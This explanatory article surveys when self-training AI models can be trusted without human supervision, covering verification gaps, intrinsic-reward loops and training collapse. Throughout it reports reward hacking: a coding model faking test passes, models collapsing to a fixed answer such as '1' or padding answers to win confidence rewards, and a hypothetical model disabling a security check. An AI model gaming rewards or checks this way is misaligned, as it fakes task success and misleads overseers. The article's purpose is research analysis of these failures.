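# When can self-training AI models be trusted to train themselves without human supervision?

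## What does it mean for an AI model to train itself?

An AI model trains itself when its own outputs, judgements or decisions supply the material for its next round of training. The practice ranges from a language model that learns from its own correct answers to school problems, up to AI agents that run experiments on their successors. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires in its definition that the process run without continuing human annotation or correction once started, and that it repeat, with each round building on the last. A model still counts as improving itself if a proof checker or a second model does part of the work.

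A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for any input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. In the simplest kind of training, people supply examples of good outputs, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that the model comes closer to reproducing them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or automated system gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This doesn't require examples of good answers, but whoever or whatever assigns the scores must be able to recognise them. To check whether training worked, developers use a held-out test, a set of problems kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar problems by having memorised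 them.

A reward only approximates what the developers want, so a model can earn a high reward without doing what they intended. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests could write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Self-training makes this worse because the behaviour rewarded in one round shapes the model that produces the training material for the next.

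### The loop, and where people enter it

In a self-training loop, the model generates outputs, a verifier judges them, and a training procedure uses the results to update the model's weights. The loop then repeats with the updated model. The verifier can be a program, a proof checker, a person, another model, or the model itself. When a model improves mainly from its own outputs, instead of from human examples or a stronger model, researchers call this bootstrapping.

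The plainest example of a model training itself comes from chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random weights and played against itself. It chose both sides' moves by searching through possible continuations, guided by its neural network. It then scored the final position by the rules of chess: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)² between the real result *z* and the result *v* that the network had predicted for each position. It also shifted the network's initial move preferences towards the moves that the search had settled on. After four hours of training, AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version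 lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

In such a loop, people normally choose the goal, supply the problems, grade the outputs, decide when to stop, and approve the new model before it replaces the old one. AlphaZero's developers chose the game, programmed its rules and fixed the length of training at 700,000 steps. Self-play supplied the positions to learn from, and the rules determined each game's result, which served as the grade. A program already handled approval in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. After each round, the new version played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this match and updated a single network continuously.

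When a self-training loop stops can determine whether it helps at all. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) mathematically analyze a very simple learner, a linear regression repeatedly refit to its own predictions. Early rounds remove random noise inherited from the original data. But in the simplest version of their model, each round also shrinks the true pattern by a constant factor. Once most of the noise is gone, this loss outweighs the benefit, so the error falls and then rises. Their learner has no verifier, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a loop that checks its answers, but it is still a reason not to run a loop for longer by default.

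### Four degrees of self-training

Kinds of self-training differ in which of the human jobs the developers hand over. This gives a rough scale of four degrees.

1. The model labels its own answers, while the problems come from elsewhere. In an experiment by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a language model wrote several answers to each request, gave each a mark out of five, and trained on its own marks.
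2. The model also writes its own problems or data. Yuan and colleagues took the requests in their main experiment from a separate, fixed model, but they showed that the model in training could write those too.
3. The model edits its own weights or its training recipe, meaning the choice of data, the size of each adjustment and the number of passes. Imagine a model that receives a new medical guideline, writes its own practice questions about it, picks the settings and launches the update.
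4. AI agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, run the whole training project. The companies are part of the way there: according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision.

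Not every system fits neatly on this scale. AlphaZero generated all of its own training games but never graded itself, because the rules of chess determined who won. Public discussion further blurs the degrees with the phrase "recursive self-improvement". CityNews notes that some companies use it for any feedback from AI into model development, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process.

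### From pattern detectors to language models

Self-training is much older than language models. Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges on the best possible detector. When it learns from its own output instead, it never quite reaches that optimum, but in any practical case it performs almost as well. Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) applied the same principle to word meanings. One task was to separate living plants from manufacturing plants in 7,538 uses of the word "plant". Two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", were enough to label about 2% of the cases. A classifier trained on these cases then labelled the others it was most confident about, added them to its training set, and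 repeated the process. Across the words tested, accuracy exceeded 96%. The method worked because text is redundant. A passage with "life" near "plant" often also contains "animal" or "species", so the classifier could use one clue to learn others.

Game programs then learned without human examples. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated human champions. Self-training reached superhuman level on tasks with complete rules and an unambiguous result, but it did not turn these programs into general learners. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

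Ordinary language has no rulebook for scoring answers, so *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an answer key. The researchers showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from the CommonsenseQA dataset. They discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, trained the original model on the rest, and repeated the process. A loop like this stalls once the model stops solving new problems, so for each failed question they gave the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. Accuracy on questions outside the training set rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. A fairer baseline is the same model trained directly on the answer key, which reached 60.0%.

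In STaR, people still supplied the questions, answers and worked examples. The model contributed only the reasoning, so STaR barely counts as self-training on the four-degree scale. The filter also let through some flawed reasoning. A blind guess among five options is right about one time in five, and Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose reasoning did not support them.

Yuan and colleagues had a model mark its own answers without an answer key. They started from Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and marked each answer three times. Training made it more likely to give its highest-scoring answer and less likely to give its lowest. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, rose from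 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The agreement between its marks and human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%.

Those figures may partly reflect longer answers, since the average answer more than doubled in length and judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The model hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later tried to address by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers. Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary because they tested only one setting for a few rounds, did not evaluate safety, and do not yet know whether reward hacking can occur in such a loop.

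The next step, now common in mathematics and programming, was to return to checking answers with something outside the model. A derivation in *STaR* had already connected its method to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 when the final answer matches the key and 0 when it doesn't, the reinforcement-learning update ignores every failed attempt, just as STaR's filter does. Developers now use reinforcement learning directly, and a program replaces the human grader by comparing answers or running code.

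### Why developers want it

The simpler reason to have models train themselves is that expert annotation is expensive, and the supply of experts doesn't grow with the amount of data models need. The other reason is that people may not be able to grade the models' work well enough. Yang and colleagues argue that as models approach or pass human level in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them. For example, a grader who can't follow a proof can't judge which of two proofs is better. Yuan and colleagues share this concern. They argue that human preferences limit the quality of a reward learned from them, and that a reward model can't improve along with the model it grades if developers freeze it after training.

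AlphaZero shows that a self-training loop can get past human level when the verifier is exact. But removing the human grader does not by itself produce a better grader. Each round of training needs a verifier that can pick out outputs better than the model's average, and researchers call the size of that improvement the generation-verification gap. If people can no longer grade the outputs, they will also have trouble checking what the loop has done to the model, which complicates the argument that human limits are a reason to leave the loop unsupervised.

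### Reliable and safe

Trust in a self-training loop can refer to its reliability or its safety. A loop is reliable if the model gets better at the intended task. It is safe if the model does not pick up unwanted behaviour during training, such as flattery, unfounded confidence, or a willingness to help with requests it used to refuse. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues provides evidence only about reliability.

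A loop can be reliable without being safe. STaR is a mild example. *EpiCaR* (2026), which used STaR as a baseline, found that STaR's gains in accuracy often came with a large loss of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. That may be tolerable in a homework helper, but a medical assistant could give more correct answers overall while being more overconfident about its wrong ones. In a more serious hypothetical case, a loop that rewards working programs makes the model a better programmer but also teaches it that switching off a security check is a quick way to make a program run.

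Zelikman and colleagues also found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not bootstrap even on addition, because the loop needs some correct answers to start from. This failure wastes computing time but probably does no other harm. A held-out accuracy test would detect it immediately, but would not detect STaR's calibration problem, because accuracy went up in that case.

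## What must be true for a round of self-training to improve a model?

GPT-2 failed to bootstrap on addition because it produced too few correct answers to learn from. But even a model that produces correct answers can fail to improve, or get worse, when it trains on its own output. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out three conditions that a round must meet to improve the model.

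The model's answers to the same question must vary in quality, or the verifier will have no better answers to select. The verifier's scores must favour the better answers. After the update, the new model's answers must be about as good as the filtered answers it learned from. The update often introduces little error, so the main difficulty is getting a verifier that favours the better answers.

### The generation-verification gap

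Write *J*(*f*) for the average quality of the answers that a model *f* gives. On mathematics problems this is simply the fraction it gets right. The generation-verification gap between the model *f* and a verifier *g* is the quality gained by filtering:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* after filtering by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

When a model judges its own answers, *f* and *g* are the same network. If *ε* is the update error, the most by which the new model's performance can differ from the quality of the filtered answers, then

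*J*(new model) − *J*(*f*) ≥ gap(*f*, *g*) − *ε*

Almost by definition, a round of self-training improves a model by at least what the filter gained minus what the training lost. This is useful because a developer can measure the filter's gain before training, by sampling the model's answers to questions with known solutions and checking whether the filter raises their average quality.

Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, and its verifier approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier keeps 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones. The kept answers are therefore 66.7% right, which is 16.7 percentage points above the model's own accuracy. If the update loses at most 5 of those points, the model still improves by at least 11.7. If the verifier instead approves 80% of the wrong answers, only 50% of the kept answers are right, and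 the model gains nothing from the round. If it approves 90% of the wrong answers, only 47% of the kept answers are right, and training on them makes the model worse.

Filtering multiplies the odds (right answers per wrong answer) by the verifier's approval rate for right answers divided by its approval rate for wrong ones. Here that ratio is 80/40, so the odds double. A stricter verifier that approves 8% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones also doubles the odds, so the answers it keeps are just as accurate, but it needs ten times as many samples to keep the same number.

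The verifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a round will help. If a model is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approves every answer agrees with the answer key 90% of the time but has a gap of zero.

Harmful verifiers occur in practice. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from each of 21 models. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so that this training would not affect the results. The 14-billion-weight version of Qwen-1.5 answered 63.9% correctly. When it rated its answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", keeping only the highest-rated answers lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When it wrote a short justification before giving its verdict, filtering raised accuracy by 1.8 points. So the sign of the gap can depend on how developers ask for the verdict.

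The definition compares answers to the *same* question. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. With the 80/40 verifier, its pooled training set would again be 66.7% right, but only because the questions it gets right now contribute more of the answers. The filter hasn't changed the share of right answers to any single question, so the gap is zero. A developer who looked only at the quality of the filtered data would wrongly expect a gain from the filter.

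The plain gap also understates what a verifier does for a strong model, since a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages over the questions:

relative gap = average of (filtered accuracy − original accuracy) / (1 − original accuracy)

In the worked example this is 16.7/50, or one third. The largest Qwen-1.5 model was right 74.6% of the time, with a plain gap of 3.6 points and a relative gap of 21.8%. Filtering therefore removed about a fifth of the shortfall on an average question. With some verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to pretrain the model, while the plain gap showed no such trend.

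Measuring the gap separately also guards against a false impression of progress. After one round of training, two of the models improved more than the filter could explain because they had learned to put their answers in the format the grading program expected. Comparing only the scores before and after training would have made this look like better mathematics.

### Why later rounds gain less

If the verifier in the worked example stayed equally good, every round would double the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 66.7%, then 80%, then 89%, and enough rounds would bring it as close to 100% as desired.

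Song and colleagues tested repeated rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights. In each round, the model judged its own answers after writing a justification, then trained on the ones it approved. The gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On MATH, a harder set of problems, this took about four rounds. With the quicker method, based on the probability of the word "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round.

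The worked example shows why, once we drop the assumption that the approval rates stay fixed. Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one faithful update, the model gives only answers that the verifier approves, so in the second round the verifier approves everything, right or wrong, and accuracy stays at 66.7%. The remaining errors are the ones the verifier can't detect, so a second gain requires a verifier that has improved, or one whose mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. Written justifications vary between attempts, which may be part of why that method lasted longer.

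The filter also discards the 20% of right answers that the verifier wrongly rejected. Researchers measure this loss with pass@*k*, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when *k* = 1, and at large *k* it shows whether the model can still find the right answer at all. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training cuts the 2% to 0.1%, that chance drops to about 10%, although ordinary accuracy on the problem falls by less than two points.

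In the repeated rounds on GSM8K, pass@*k* rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*. The 7-billion-weight model became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often, but lost solutions it had reached only occasionally. That loss can hold back later rounds, because they train on the rare correct answers from earlier ones, and a verifier can't select answers the model no longer produces.

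Song and colleagues repeated this experiment with two other verifiers. Pass@*k* at large *k* did not fall when they filtered with the answer key, but it fell again when they filtered with the much larger 72-billion-weight model. This suggests that the verifier's mistakes caused the fall, since repetition alone did no damage. However, the experiment used a single small model on one dataset, and the answer key is the best verifier anyone could have.

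Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to capture the levelling-off in a pair of equations. They measure a model as a solver by its uncertainty about a single answer, and as a verifier by its uncertainty about the best of several answers that it has scored itself. Both uncertainties fall during training at a rate that depends on the gap between them, with the solver's falling faster. The gap *G* then shrinks exponentially towards a limit:

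*G*(*t*) ≈ *δe*<sup>−*k*(*α*−*β*)*t*</sup> + *G*<sub>∞</sub>

Here *t* is training time, *α* and *β* set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, *k* sets how strongly the gap drives both, and *δ* is the part of the starting gap that training can use up. Most of the gain comes early, and a larger starting gap predicts a better end point. The curves fit the training runs in the study, but Sun and colleagues assumed that the solver improves faster than the verifier and did not derive this from how the networks work. Uncertainty is also a risky stand-in for quality, because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer.

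Their equations also allow for nothing worse than a plateau, but performance can decline in real loops. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a loop called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions, another answers them, and majority voting supplies the labels. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at round 4, roughly held for some rounds, and declined from round 9. The linear regression described earlier, refit to its own predictions, also improved and then declined.

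To tell when to stop training, Wang and colleagues fit a small language model to the text of each round and measure how much worse it predicts the text of the next. A difference near zero means that the loop is producing nothing new. In this run, the difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Diversity and the other usual warning signs fluctuated without a clear signal. The measure can show that a loop has stopped producing anything new, but not that the model is improving, because new kinds of mistakes also count as novel.

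### When checking is no easier than answering

Self-training relies on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is plausible for a long calculation, but a model that never learned who wrote a certain novel has little to check a guess against.

Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The 21 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, answered between 6% and 46% of them correctly, which left plenty of room for improvement. No model's gap reached one point, and several were negative, the lowest being −2.3 points. Even on small Sudoku puzzles, where solutions are easy to check in principle, only a few of the largest models gained much from checking their own.

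*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the earlier result on trivia by following individual facts through training. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion weights on paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to state the fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was correct. All eight learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training on the same facts. It opened again when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state a fact sooner than the ability to recognise it.

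They found a similar pattern in the commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They couldn't control these models' training data, so they compared facts that people write about more or less often: share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the answer for the most obscure facts. They could recognise it but not state it for facts with somewhat better coverage, and could do both for facts with the best coverage.

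There is therefore a factual gap, at least for half-learned facts, but self-training may not be able to exploit it. Davidson and colleagues mostly measured what a user would see, with half of the proposed answers true and half false, and the false ones supplied from outside. In a self-training loop, the model produces the false answers itself, and those are presumably the ones it is least able to reject. Ordinary trivia questions also mix facts that a model knows well, half knows and has never seen, so averaging the results could hide a small gap on some of them. The two results are compatible, but Song and colleagues' is more relevant to training because they filtered the models' own answers.

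Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still approved both. This is a warning for any loop that deals with changing facts, because a verifier in this state can't tell current answers from outdated ones, like the verifier above that passed 80% of each.

### Can a closed loop add anything new?

A more general objection to self-training rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't increase the information it carries about its source. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this theorem to "information-closed" self-training loops, which receive no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment, and no judgements from a fixed verifier that is independent of the current model. Everything such a loop produces comes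 from the current model and chance, so the next model can't systematically contain more information about the world than the current one. It will usually contain slightly less, because sampling and training are imperfect.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. A model can contain information that it can't readily use. For example, it can quickly calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be impractically slow. Self-training can do part of that search in advance and store the result in the weights. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, because it concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already rates highly.

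They tested it by sampling 50 answers to each question, keeping the one to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and training on those. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, improved by 19% on MATH relative to its earlier accuracy, but by under 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B improved by about 9% on MATH, with a wide margin of error. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, since they come from the best point in each training run, not the end.

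Sharpening is limited by how rarely the original model gives its own top answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a quantity called coverage, the average of 1/*p* over all questions, where *p* is the probability that the original model gives its top answer. If *p* is one in a thousand, that answer turns up about once in a thousand samples. They prove that any method that only draws answers from the model and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to coverage. Deliberately exploring unlikely answers can get around the limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

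A more basic problem is that the theory guarantees progress towards the answer the model favours, which may not be correct. In the experiments, correct answers tended to have higher probability. But selecting from more samples sometimes reduced accuracy, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because short answers scored well despite omitting the reasoning needed to get them right.

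Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, question whether the theorem measures the right thing. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every good chess strategy from the rules alone. It therefore wrongly implies that AlphaZero, which became superhuman by playing itself, learned almost nothing from doing so. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring epiplexity instead, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity without new input from outside. They add that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task. A body of consistently mistaken proofs would presumably have plenty of structure too.

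Taken this way, the objection holds for facts but is much weaker for reasoning. Self-training cannot give a model yesterday's football scores, but it may lead the model to a proof that follows from axioms it already knows, since finding the proof takes more work and no new facts. The loop still needs some way to tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

Even a little outside checking may help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers ten times. The amount of new content per rewrite fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. This is only suggestive for self-training, because the models weren't retrained and more change between drafts doesn't necessarily mean better drafts.

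## What happens when the model is its only judge?

Some self-training loops have no answer key, proof checker or second model to judge the outputs. They use reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward, a score that depends only on the model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. Such a loop needs only a supply of questions, so it could run even where nobody knows the answers. It often works well at first, sometimes as well as training on true answers. But if it runs long enough, accuracy usually falls while the reward stays high or keeps rising, a failure known as training collapse.

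### Confidence and agreement

A language model writes its output as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Confidence rewards use these probabilities. One version takes the average log-probability of the *n* tokens in a response *y*:

*r*(*y*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*y*<sub>1</sub>) + log *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub>) + … + log *p*(*y*<sub>*n*</sub>)]

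Here *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability the model gave to token *t*, given the question and the tokens before it. A response scores −0.11 if each token had a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5. Training on this reward therefore favours responses the model was already sure of.

Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question. In majority voting, the model answers the question *N* times, and each response earns

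*r*(*y*) = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the *N* answers, and 0 otherwise.

Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half. The method assumes that answers the model gives consistently are more likely to be right. It also needs answers a program can compare, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen published methods into these two families. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper leaves out methods like that of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model writes out a score for each answer.

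### Majority-vote training, step by step

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues applied majority voting to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Each training step went as follows.

1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program extracted the final answer from each solution and found the most common answer to each problem.
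3. Every solution with the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0.
4. The training procedure compared each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31 solutions to that problem. It made solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions end in 45 and the rest end in other numbers. Each solution that ends in 45 scores 1 − 19/31 = 0.39, so it becomes more probable. Every other solution scores 0 − 20/31 = −0.65, so it becomes less probable. The calculation is the same whether or not 45 is correct. If all 32 solutions agree, every score is zero and the problem no longer changes the model.

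The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested each trained version on separate competition problems. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with every training set. With two of the sets, MATH and 919 older problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its peak accuracy essentially matched that of training on true answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly competition-style problems. Here too, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

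This is reward hacking, and Shafayat and colleagues argue that the reward encourages it. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward without solving anything. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records a clear example after majority-vote training. Asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote depends only on final answers, so the model gets no reward for good reasoning if a fixed answer wins more reliably.

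The collapse on DAPO was abrupt. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. A developer without an answer key can use both jumps as warning signs, although a rising reward alone could also mean that training is working.

Performance also collapsed on the easier MATH problems, but only after more than two passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights and is not specialised in mathematics. This model also remained stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, with mixed results on AIME.

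### Why the most popular answer wins

The earlier work on sharpening showed that a model can improve by concentrating probability on answers it already favours. He and colleagues prove a related result for majority voting. Their starting point is a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the most popular answer to a question has a share *p* of the model's answers, the best balance between reward and penalty gives it a new share of

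*p*<sub>new</sub> = *p* *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> / (*p* *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> + 1 − *p*)

This multiplies the odds of the popular answer by *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup>, whether or not that answer is right. A good verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor.

If *β* = 1, the odds of the most common answer grow by a factor of about 2.72 in each round. If a wrong answer starts with 40% of the votes, the right answer has 30%, and the rest are scattered, the wrong answer's share rises to 64% after one full update, 83% after two, and 93% after three. The right answer's share falls to 18%, then 8%, then about 3.5%. If the right answer had started with 40%, it would have risen just as quickly.

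According to the theorem, the share of the initially most popular answer converges to 100%. With full updates, the remaining distance is eventually multiplied by *e*<sup>−1/*β*</sup> each round, or 0.37 in this example. This requires that the most popular answer to each question stay the same throughout and that every update make at least some minimum progress. Real updates go only part of the way, so three rounds in the example correspond to many training steps.

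He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. The most common answer to each problem never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used only eight answers per question, so chance can easily change which answer wins the vote when the leading answer's share is only 7% to 15%.

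The calculation also measures the penalty from the latest model in each round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64%, but the penalties used in practice are far too weak to have this effect. When He and colleagues added one with *β* = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that setting, *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> has 87 digits, so the penalty sets practically no limit on how far a popular answer can rise.

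Taken literally, the theorem predicts that accuracy will plateau, not collapse. If the original majority answer wins on every question, accuracy ends up at the share of questions on which that answer was right, which is often higher than the accuracy of a single answer. A model that answers "1" to everything no longer gives its original majority answers, so by then the assumption of a stable majority has failed. This is probably because all questions share one set of weights, so an update that increases agreement on one question can change the answers to others. The check with four separate problems couldn't reveal this. The theorem therefore explains why the loop can't correct the model's consistent mistakes, but the argument Shafayat and colleagues make about fixed answers better explains the collapse.

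He and colleagues also tested sharpening with a confidence reward, the average log-probability defined above. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with 100 passes per problem. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

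Training on a mistake can still help with other problems. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained the model on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This is thin evidence, because those two problems were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly.

### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

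To test whether the choice of reward matters, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems with five intrinsic rewards. One was majority voting, and the other four measured confidence in different ways. The failures followed from the formulas used to calculate the rewards.

The most direct confidence reward is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token lowers this product, because its probability is below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token response scores 0.90 and a 100-token response scores 0.37. The model learned to give overly brief answers, because leaving out the reasoning raised the reward.

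Averaging over tokens removes this bias but introduces one toward repetitive text. Repeated text is easy to predict, so padding a response with it improves the average. Models became repetitive when trained on two rewards of this kind, the average log-probability and a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Zhang and colleagues also saw responses that repeated a few tokens until they reached the length limit.

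Performance declined more gradually when the reward was majority voting or self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the model's token probabilities are from an even spread over its vocabulary. Neither reward caused a collapse within one pass through the data.

He and colleagues then varied four training settings, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Sampling more answers per question made majority voting collapse sooner, within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the training pass. More votes should identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but He and colleagues suggest that they also strengthen the push towards it. Splitting each batch of outputs into many small updates was even worse, and in the most extreme setting the model collapsed within 20 steps. By the later updates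 the model had already changed, so the rewards no longer matched its current behaviour.

Finally, they combined the settings that had worked best and kept training. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Step counts aren't directly comparable across studies because the number of problems per step varies. This run used 64 problems per step, so it collapsed after about 64,000 problems, counting repeats. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, so performance in their study peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems.

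He and colleagues conclude that all intrinsic methods eventually fail and that better engineering will not prevent it. Their results are strong evidence against the particular fixes they tried, but they don't establish such a general claim. Self-certainty stayed stable in several settings, although it hardly improved the model in those settings, and the longest run used a single small model.

### Collapse as a diagnostic

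He et al. argue that a model takes longer to collapse when its initial confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. They propose using the time to collapse to choose which model to put through expensive reinforcement learning with true answers.

The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, reward accuracy is zero, because the vote rewards every response and the key would reward none. The name can mislead, because "model collapse" usually means the loss of diversity and accuracy when successive models train on earlier models' outputs.

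Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the later a model collapsed, the more it generally gained from training on true answers. Pass@*k* predicted this gain less reliably. It is also uninformative for multiple-choice questions when *k* is large, because even a model that guesses will eventually pick the right option.

The test takes less computation than full training because a developer can choose settings that speed up collapse. With these settings, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, with roughly the same ranking as before. The researchers estimate that testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them all on true answers.

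He and colleagues say the test needs no true answers, but their formula for reward accuracy uses them. A developer without an answer key would have to detect collapse from other signs, such as a sudden jump in reward, which might produce a different ranking. The models also fall into two groups, one collapsing between steps 14 and 22 and the other between steps 112 and 195. With only seven models, much of the correlation could come from the difference between these groups. The measure can probably rule out a poor candidate, but it is less convincing for choosing between two good ones.

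### When a closed loop is tolerable

The size of the training set strongly affects whether the model collapses. He et al. ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three different random seeds, and the same difference appeared each time.

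One explanation, which Shafayat and colleagues favour, is that training stops by itself. At 32 problems per step, a model with a 32-problem training set sees each problem 600 times. It soon answers each problem the same way every time, so all the scores are zero and its weights stop changing. With 16,384 problems, it sees each one about once, and new disagreements among its answers keep pushing it towards a shortcut that works for every problem. Another explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that a small set changes the model only locally. They found that the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. Both explanations could be right.

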